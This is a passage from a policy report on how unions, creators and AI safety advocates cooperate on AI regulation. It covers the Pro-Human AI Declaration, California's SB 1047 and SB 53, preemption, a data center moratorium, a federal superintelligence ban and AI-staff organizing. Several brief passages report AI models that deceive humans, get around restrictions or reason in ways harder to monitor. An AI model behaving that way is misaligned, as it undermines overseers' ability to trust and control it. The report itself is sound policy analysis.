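Kwan has instead dealt with that concern as a producer of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks what sort of world his child will live in. He interviews researchers who expect AI to kill everyone, enthusiasts who expect it to cure diseases, and the heads of leading AI companies. A viewer may well leave more worried about extinction. But the film and the coalition are separate, and a screenwriter who supports the four pillars has not thereby endorsed the views of Roher's interviewees. Keeping them separate is probably sensible because the coalition wants to recruit throughout Hollywood, where people can agree on consent and jobs much more easily than on extinction.

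The three programs compare as follows.

| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Letter to Congress | Creators Coalition on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Economic Policy Institute, with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups | Filmmakers, actors and technology reformers |
| Unions that signed | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | AFL-CIO, American Federation of Teachers, Writers Guild of America West and five others | None as founders; supporters join as individuals |
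| Jobs | Shared prosperity; democratic support for changes to work | Workers' rights and livelihoods at the center of federal law | Job protection and transition plans |
| Consent | Deletion of personal data from training sets | No demand | Transparency, consent and compensation |
| Frontier development | Prohibition on superintelligence until science and the public agree | No demand | No demand |

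### Commitments and joint action

None of these documents obliges a signatory to spend money, lobby for a bill or refuse a contract with an AI company. Those who signed the declaration agreed with its spirit, those who signed the letter made a request to Congress, and supporters of the Creators Coalition backed a set of aims for their industry. Weingarten called the declaration the mission statement of a "key demanding coalition" and described a statement of principles as the place to start, which implies that what the signatories did afterwards matters more than the text.

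In February 2026, before the declaration came out, the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. It was running in five states by early March. The campaign group Ekō collects signatures for the declaration and promises to deliver them to policymakers and company executives. Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), describes AI as built on "our collective human knowledge and creativity" and links to an article on New York nurses who lost work to AI. Ekō evidently expects complaints like these to persuade visitors to sign, though the declaration treats them only in general terms.

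Some of the same people have also built a permanent organization, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations, a chief executive and an executive director. Its co-founders include the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre and Tomicah Tillemann, who signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. But no union or creators' body sits on its five-member steering committee, where the institute has a seat beside two philanthropic organizations, a research institute and a consultancy-style group called Ergo Impact. The coalition works on policy coordination, technical design, cooperation between middle-sized countries, messaging, and markets, and none of these areas is specifically about bargaining, workplace rules or licensing.

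The largest joint event so far was the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, which drew nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions*, listed AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler among the scheduled speakers. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile commentary from the left, reports that Shuler and Weingarten shared the platform with Bannon. The AFL-CIO had never signed the declaration, so Shuler's appearance brought it closer to the institute, although speaking at the event was a smaller step than endorsing the institute's policy.

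The speakers had different reasons for being there, though Representatives Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, the Republican from the neighboring Texas district, can both sign a principle that keeps humans in charge. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Casar calling for a ban on AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Roy feared mass unemployment and argued that God gave people dominion over the planet, which makes technology their tool.

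Sanders and Bannon would have more trouble agreeing on a treaty. Sanders told NPR that he hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate one to pause advanced AI development. Bannon, who followed him on stage, wanted to stop exchanging chips, technology and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A government could in principle do both, since rivals have signed arms treaties before. But a pause would require Chinese officials to agree to inspections and share information, and Bannon's policy is meant to cut such contacts. WYSO concluded that the two men showed little sign of agreement on how to regulate AI.

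Sanders also promised that the following week he would introduce the bill he and Casar had planned, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill goes further than the declaration, which would let scientists and the public lift the prohibition. The teachers and the actors can therefore stand by their signatures without supporting the bill.

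## Union and creator support for frontier safety bills

California's SB 1047 was the fullest test of union and creator support for a frontier safety bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and the legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that year.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year. The agency could not have lowered the dollar amounts, so a cheap model would have stayed outside the law however capable it was.

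Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that said how it would test for danger. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could sue over violations. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The strongest clause barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill defined that term as:

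- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
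- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Neither mass layoffs, however costly, nor a deepfake of an actor would have qualified. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats reserved for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics and several kinds of security expert, but none for workers or creators.

The whistleblower rules came closest to ordinary labor law. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could take safety concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not punish them for it, even if the company had broken no law. But the rules only protected people who worked for AI developers, few of whom belong to unions.

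### Who endorsed it, and when

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 2024) listed 39 registered supporters, many of them AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. The only union among them was the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). No organization of actors, writers, musicians or visual artists was listed in support or opposition.

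Most of the other well-known endorsements came in September, after the legislature had passed the bill. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reprints a press release from the sponsors that lists SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and more than 180 artists as supporters. The Iron Workers' support is surprising because construction unions get work from data centers, but SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from building one, which may have made it easy to endorse. The list comes from the sponsors and doesn't show whether a union lobbied for the bill or only endorsed it.

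In its letter to Newsom about SB 1047, which The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) made public, SAG-AFTRA described the bill's safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. The union said it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had already been victims of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. SB 1047 would not have helped with either problem, but the union treated both as evidence that AI companies do not prevent harm unless the law makes them. It called the bill "a measured first step". This is a reasonable argument about the companies' incentives, although the theft of performers' voices is little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

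On September 24 more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians followed with an open letter under the name Artists for Safe AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the other signers. They thanked Newsom for signing the two replica bills a week before, told him that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone", and reminded him that they had voted for him. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

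The Verge called the artists' letter the first organized celebrity effort for AI regulation beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills at the time, nearly all about replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and had never before backed one outside its industry. The union's president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and 12 national board members signed the letter, so the leadership clearly supported it. It is harder to tell whether ordinary members cared as much.

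The comedian Adam Conover campaigned for SB 1047 without sharing its sponsors' view of extinction risk. He said in a video that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. He could still support the bill because it required only tests and safeguards.

A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter and that many had read the whole bill. The sponsors were also recruiting supporters through a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, which asked creators and influencers to record short videos and offered them talking points or a draft script. Scripted help is normal in lobbying, but it makes the videos weaker evidence of conviction than the letter from the union's own leaders.

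The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) connected catastrophic risk with training data more directly than anyone else. Its president, Tim Friedlander, and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Newsom on September 19, asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The letter presented the bills as one set of transparency and accountability rules (NAVA, 2024). It does not mention bioweapons, extinction or, more surprisingly, voice actors' pay. Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28 and vetoed SB 1047 the next day.

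### Why the replica bills passed and SB 1047 did not

An obvious reading is that Newsom gave performers what they wanted in their own trade and ignored them outside it. According to The Verge's anonymous source, some of the letter's signatories felt before the veto that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare to make people think he had dealt with AI, though others still trusted him. If that reading is right, safety advocates gain little from having creators lobby with them, however many sign.

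But the bills had very different opponents. The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, at first opposed AB 1836, the bill on dead performers, but was neutral on both replica bills by the time they reached Newsom, according to Deadline's *Lawmakers await Gavin Newsom’s signature on AI legislation, opioid epidemic measure*. The studios had less to lose by then because they had agreed to informed consent for replicas in the contract that ended the 2023 strike.

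SB 1047 would have bound AI companies to rules they had not agreed to. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a campaign to kill the bill, and that more than 130 start-up founders joined the opposition. Nancy Pelosi and at least seven other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. The campaign weakened the bill's support in the legislature. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1, but the margin was 30 to 9 when it returned in August. The Assembly vote, recorded in Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* as 48 to 16, was short of the two-thirds of members needed to override a veto.

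| Bill | Union and creator supporters | Industry position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 (2024), replicas in performers' contracts | SAG-AFTRA, as sponsor | Studios neutral | Signed |
| AB 1836 (2024), replicas of dead performers | SAG-AFTRA, as sponsor; Recording Academy | Studios neutral after opposing it | Signed |
| SB 1047 (2024), frontier safety | SEIU from June or earlier; SAG-AFTRA, NAVA and other unions by September | Most large AI companies and trade groups opposed | Vetoed |
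| AB 412 (2025), copyrighted works in training data | SAG-AFTRA and the Concept Art Association, as sponsors | Technology trade groups opposed | Not enacted in 2025 |

AB 412 helps separate the two explanations. If creators could win whenever a bill concerned their own work, it should have done better than it did. The bill would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their registered works. An official analysis by the California Legislature lists creators' associations and labor groups in support, and the technology trade group TechNet among the opponents. The bill did not become law in 2025, and Politico's *California Decoded* called that year a "disappointing outing" for copyright protection in the state.

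Unions have had the same experience, even on dismissal, one of their core concerns. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to stop employers from letting software fire people without human oversight, even though both chambers had passed it with strong support, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*.

Newsom's explanations for vetoing SB 1047 also point to the industry as one reason among others. In his veto message, which Wikipedia quotes, he objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and wrote that "adaptability is critical". Taken at face value, this objection is an argument for a broader bill. He also agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Twelve days earlier, in an interview at a Salesforce conference, he had talked about competition instead. He said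 that California dominates AI and added, "I want to maintain our dominance". He worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers and asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

The trade explanation still has some merit, because SAG-AFTRA worked much harder on its own bills. It sponsored both replica bills. SAG-AFTRA reported that its vice president, Jodi Long, testified for AB 1836 at a Senate committee hearing in July, where the bill passed 11 to 0. Its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, lobbied the governor's office, and the union credits her with helping to secure his approval. The union's letter on SB 1047 arrived when only the governor's decision remained. So 2024 was a poor test of what creators could achieve for a frontier bill if they supported it from the drafting stage onward.

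On balance, opposition to the bills explains Newsom's decisions better than their subject matter does. The outcome seems to have depended on whom a bill would regulate and how strictly. Newsom signed AB 2013, which also regulates AI developers but only requires them to describe their training data. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them to show that they had met safety requirements before releasing a model.

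SB 53, Wiener's next frontier bill, fits this pattern. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it deals with catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, but it mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Unions and creators had not asked for any of those concessions. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that three Senate committees had passed the bill with no votes against it. A frontier safety rule could therefore win the same governor's signature once the industry had less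 to object to.

### Defending state laws against preemption

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that AI should be regulated nationally, and this debate continued after the bill failed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked legislators to vote no and support "a national approach", on the grounds that separate state rules would fragment the law. Several California Democrats in Congress also pointed to federal efforts. Supporters replied that Congress is slow and California should go first. From 2025 on, the industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

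Their first large effort was against a 2025 budget provision that would have suspended most state AI laws. Unions, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed it, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment to remove it. Her state has many professional musicians and a law against copying their voices with AI. Days earlier she had negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the suspension to five years and spared some state laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but she abandoned it. Under that compromise, musicians might have kept much of their protection while states lost the power to enforce a law like SB 53.

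The senators agreed on less than the margin suggests. They could vote to delete the provision without supporting any particular state law, and those who would never have supported SB 1047 could do so because they disliked federal interference with states.

The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, with a national policy framework that asked Congress to set uniform AI rules and override the states' own. This time a prominent member of the alliance welcomed the proposal. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the actors' union praised the framework's recognition of human creativity and strongly supported its call for a federal law against abusive digital replicas. It urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill on that subject. The union also agreed that courts should settle disputes over unlicensed training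 without new legislation, which sits awkwardly with its sponsorship of AB 412. (One could reconcile them by saying that AB 412 helps owners find out whether they have a case to bring to court.)

The statement, as TheWrap quotes it, does not mention preemption. SAG-AFTRA may have wanted to secure the parts it liked and fight the rest later. Still, only weeks after publicly signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the union praised a plan that could have removed SB 53. Safety advocates who count on actors to defend state frontier laws should take this episode seriously. A federal digital replica law could most easily replace the state protections that actors themselves rely on.

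The AFL-CIO, the larger labor federation, took a different position. That spring it had joined Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and, belatedly, the Future of Life Institute in asking Congress to let states go further than federal law. In June, unions at its convention in Minneapolis were discussing the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would regulate AI lightly and bar states and cities from doing more. The teachers and several other unions were already skeptical of such legislation, according to People's World's *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, warned that labor would not support any 2028 presidential candidate who refused workers a say over AI, and she singled out Newsom and Trump.

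Shuler's condition was that workers have a say. A candidate could meet it while ignoring catastrophic risk, because it did not require limits on frontier training. Labor and safety advocates also mean different things by "AI safety" when they defend state authority. The AFL-CIO says it is advancing "strong AI safety laws in the states", but the example it gives is the bill on automated firing, while a safety advocate would use those words for SB 53. This difference does not matter when the goal is to keep states free to legislate, because both kinds of law need that freedom.

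This largely explains why blocking a bill is easier than writing one. Each group can oppose a federal ban on state AI laws to protect its own law, without discussing the others'. To write a bill together, they have to decide whether the threshold is a sum of money or a number of operations, whether workers get a seat on the board, and whether to add a rule on training data that would attract both supporters and opponents. NAVA avoided having to choose by asking for two separate bills, which meant Newsom could sign one and veto the other.

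Congressional procedure also helps opponents of preemption. Most bills fail if Congress takes no action, so opponents can block preemption with enough lawmakers who dislike the proposed text, even if no alternative has majority support.

The advantage shrinks when a federal bill includes something one partner wants. Blackburn's compromise would have left some likeness laws in place, and the White House promised action on replicas in its framework. A future sponsor could offer unions limits on workplace surveillance in return for giving up state frontier rules. In a 2026 letter, labor and safety groups asked for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would rule out that trade, but unions remain free to accept it.

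## What each group means by slowing AI

People who want to "slow AI" may mean slower adoption at work, slower construction of data centers, or slower training of frontier models. Unions mostly seek slower adoption, through contracts and workplace laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies in Congress have proposed a halt to data center construction, which would reduce work for construction unions. Safety advocates care most about frontier training. One can slow without the others. For example, a developer can train a stronger model in existing data centers even while offices refuse to buy its previous one.

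### Slower adoption at work

The 2023 Hollywood contracts let studios use AI but limit its adoption by making it less profitable. Under the writers' contract, AI output does not count as literary material or source material. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft, it therefore cannot reduce her credit and her rights in the script by treating her as someone adapting another author's work. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

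The actors' terms depend on how a producer makes a digital replica. If the actor takes part, for instance by being scanned on set, the producer must get consent for a reasonably specific use and pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. A replica built from old footage also generally requires consent, but the actor has to negotiate the price. Producers cannot count replicas of extras toward the contract's minimum number of human extras. The terms are weakest on synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that do not copy any particular actor. A producer who wants to cast one in a human's place must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but does not need its permission.

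Neither these terms nor the tougher ones that SAG-AFTRA negotiated in May 2026 bind AI developers. A safety advocate might still welcome them, because if employers buy less AI, developers earn less, investors put in less, and dangerous models arrive later. Each step is plausible, but the delay is short when revenue grows quickly. Suppose a developer's revenue triples every year and limits on adoption permanently cut it by 5 percent. The developer then reaches any given level of revenue ln(1/0.95)/ln 3 years late, or about 17 days. A 20 percent cut would cause a delay of about two and a half months, and a 50 percent cut would cause one of less than eight months. Film and television studios probably account for much less than 5 percent of AI companies' revenue.

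This calculation assumes that the limits lower revenue but not its growth rate. If they reduced growth instead, the delay would lengthen over time. A developer whose revenue multiplies by 2.5 each year instead of tripling needs about 2.4 years for a ninefold increase instead of two, a delay of almost five months. But only limits across much of the economy, in many countries, would have that effect, and no union has won anything close. Investors also fund training runs before the revenue arrives, based on what they expect AI to earn. An investor who expects AI to do most office work within a decade is unlikely to sell because of a contract for screenwriters. These limits may be well worth having for the people they protect, but safety advocates should not count on them to delay AI.

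### Slower construction of data centers

A shortage of computing power would affect developers more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. Sanders introduced the bill on March 25 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A House companion bill of the same name followed on June 24.

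The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks, whatever their owners use them for. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the moratorium:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
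- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take government subsidies, and the affected communities can reject them
- new data centers create union jobs, with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts that set terms for a whole construction site in advance)

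Few other bills combine the concerns of unions and safety advocates so explicitly. The bill's findings cite Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. They also quote the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and 2025 superintelligence statement. The sponsors use the words "existential risks" in their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), but not in the bill itself.

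The sponsors seem to weigh the two concerns differently. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders talks about billionaires reshaping the economy, democracy and the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez starts with surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, then calls for a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society". She may well mean damage to society rather than extinction.

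The moratorium would slow frontier training indirectly. Existing data centers would keep running, and a developer short of capacity could shift computing power from customers to its next training run, so ordinary users might feel the shortage before frontier researchers did. The effect on training would grow over a year or two, because developers have relied on ever larger clusters of chips and the ban on upgrades would make it hard to install new chips in old buildings. To keep construction from moving abroad, the bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training, to countries without comparable laws. No country is likely to have laws that satisfy the whole list soon, so in practice this would nearly be a worldwide export ban on American AI hardware.

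The conditions are also weaker than they look, because Congress cannot bind a later Congress. A future majority that wanted the data centers but not the safety review could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions.

The building trades want data center construction to go ahead. It employs large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, often for years if a site grows in stages, and apprentices need such projects to complete their training. For these members, the job loss that other unions fear from AI is a forecast, while the construction work is available now. Sanders evidently had them in mind when he required union labor. But the requirement applies only to data centers built after the moratorium ends, so an electrician would have to give up work today for better terms on a project that Congress might never allow.

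Safety advocates could instead ask the building trades to support rules on training, such as SB 1047, which the Iron Workers supported. But construction work still depends partly on training, because companies build the largest data centers expecting to train and run larger models. A strict limit on frontier training would make some of those data centers pointless.

### A pause on training and a ban on superintelligence

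Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targeted training itself with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3 and unveiled in full on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

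Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early that month, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered chatbots already on sale. The September 23 press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions include a second test, which a system meets if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the government. A system could meet this test without being better than people at most things.

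The bill would also ban AI with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar says this part would ban "AI building AI", in which models do the research that produces their successors.

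This is the part of the bill most open to attack. In its subtitle, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' September 23 release does describe existing models that get around restrictions, create new viruses and automate AI research. Casar had already replied that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He can defend this if the department removes a dangerous capability and lets the rest of the model stay on the market, and the bill does have the department supervise such removals. But researchers don't yet know whether engineers can remove deception from a model and leave its other abilities intact, and how much of today's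 AI would survive the law depends on the answer.

Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the pause's threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Companies above that threshold would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

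A person who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says this applies to company decision-makers and outsiders who act recklessly. The sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty", under which they would lose their charters and surrender the technology to the government for destruction. Sanders compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The analogy suits the fear behind the bill better than the offense itself, because a prosecutor can recognize a bomb much more easily than a model that exceeds people in "most domains".

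No union appears to have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the endorsers as experts and current employees of AI companies. It quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who, speaking only for himself, expects "an existential catastrophe" on the current path. The teachers' and actors' unions had already signed a declaration that includes a ban on superintelligence, so endorsing the bill would have been a smaller step for them than for other unions.

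Unions may be absent partly because the bill offers them little. The sponsors' summaries do not mention jobs, wages or bargaining, and the department's advisory board would consist of technical experts, with no seat for labor. The data center bill at least included a promise of union work. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also hesitated. It praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

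In April 2026, Sanders gathered union leaders at a press conference to push Congress for the data center moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, names Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, the other large teachers' union.

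In their reported remarks, they asked for other things. Shuler called it "reckless and dangerous" to race to advance AI "at all costs" without protections for people. Fain compared AI companies' promises to those made for NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that many autoworkers blame for factory closures. He demanded a fair share of the profits and has also been pressing for a 32-hour week. Pringle insisted that robots cannot replace teachers. Weingarten came closest to a safety advocate's demand, as she wanted Congress and the administration to make sure that "the human being is in charge of society".

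None of these quotations contains a call to limit frontier training or even to stop building data centers. Shuler would have had difficulty supporting the moratorium because construction unions belong to her federation. A 32-hour week is not a way of slowing AI, and it may depend on AI making workers more productive. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, has asked for a human safety driver in every robotaxi, which would limit adoption without affecting language model developers.

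On December 2, Sanders combined the different kinds of slowing in a Senate speech in which he called AI "a national emergency". He first warned of the loss of "many millions of jobs", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, but said his greatest concern was the future of the human race. He cited Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He pointed to local votes against data centers as evidence of public support, though most of those votes were about electricity bills and noise, according to Landes. He also denied being a Luddite, saying that AI under democratic control could help medicine and research, the Hindustan Times reported.

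Two days before the speech, Anthropic announced a small slowdown. Amodei wrote that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) overstates this as halting development. Still, six weeks is much longer than the 17 days in the revenue example, and the delay came from a decision about training rather than a limit on customers.

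The bill had not left committee by then. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. The new majorities should help it get a hearing, but Trump opposes such rules and could veto it. No union has publicly supported the bill yet.

### AI company staff as organized labor

Employees of AI companies could slow frontier training by refusing to do it, without waiting for Congress. In a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander urges them to organize but doesn't think they need a conventional union. An official union, which needs majority support in a secret ballot, can make the employer bargain but not reach an agreement. Alexander recommends that a couple of researchers form a looser group, call it a research council if "union" sounds too hostile, and rely on the law's protection for concerted activity. One such group, the Coalition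 of Concerned AI Staff, already exists.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. A company may still hire permanent replacements during a strike over working conditions. The act excludes supervisors and managers. Many senior researchers at AI companies lead teams, so the act may not protect the people whose departure would hurt a company most.

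The National Labor Relations Act offers limited protection to workers who complain on the public's behalf. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the act can protect workers who look beyond their own employer, for example by appealing to legislators, but that the link to their interests as employees can be too weak for the act to apply. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board applied a similar limit to nursing home workers who had reported excessive heat to the state. The board found that the act did not protect them because they had acted out of concern for the residents. A researcher who protests because a model might help someone make a pathogen is in much the same position.

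Alexander expects the argument that a catastrophe would also ruin working conditions at OpenAI to fail. A general disaster counts as a workplace issue only if it harms the workplace more than everything else. Staff have a stronger case when they object to the automation of their own research. That demand overlaps with Casar's ban on "AI building AI", and researchers who don't worry about extinction could support it to keep their jobs.

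Alexander also thinks a union could have made OpenAI more careful in October, when it fired three safety researchers for allegedly leaking information about risky experiments. He thinks the accusations were probably false. A union could also hold companies to the promises they made in September about independent evaluators, or demand to know how they divide computing power. It might help even managers whom the staff trust, because outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promise when its employees can make trouble if the company breaks it.

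Alexander's most ambitious idea relies on unions' partial exemption from antitrust law. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow research, a court might find the agreement illegal because competitors would be restricting what they produce. Alexander imagines that OpenAI's managers order staff to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The staff ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike over the same design. If they would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear falling behind the other.

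The exemption is strongest when unions act in their own interest and do not combine with employers, as the Supreme Court said in 1941. In 1945 the court denied it to a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out competing equipment. In 1965 it held that a union cannot agree with one group of employers to impose terms on others. Alexander's plan therefore looks safest if the staff devise it themselves. If Sam Altman quietly encouraged his employees to organize a strike at Anthropic, the unions would be carrying out an agreement between companies.

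Alexander concedes that this example may be borderline legal, particularly if the demand is purely political. He would welcome the attempt anyway, because the publicity would help and a lawsuit might last beyond the date when he expects human-level AI. That argument suits a movement better than an individual researcher, who would have to pay a lawyer if the forecast were wrong.

Alexander admits that an agreement between two laboratories would not bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, but he hopes governments would take it as the starting point for a wider pause. It isn't clear how many employees want a pause, since many own shares that would lose value if their company slowed down. So far, staff have supported Sanders's bill by signing their own names, which doesn't take time away from their employers' research. Alexander urges them to organize soon, because AI that automates research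 could take away their bargaining power as early as 2027.

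## Whether copyright and consent rules reduce catastrophic risk

Unlike a moratorium, which would slow AI directly, copyright law might slow it as a side effect, by making developers pay for the books, pictures and recordings they train on. Some safety advocates have therefore proposed funding creators' lawsuits. Whether this approach would make a catastrophe less likely depends on which of the creators' demands the law grants and how easily a rich company can meet them.

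### Consent, compensation and transparency

Consent rules let the owner of a work refuse to have it used for AI training. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue a company for training AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. Compensation rules get the owner paid. The Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Deborah Ross introduced in 2023, would let independent musicians bargain as a group with AI developers over payment, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Transparency rules give the owner only information, which she needs some other law to act on.

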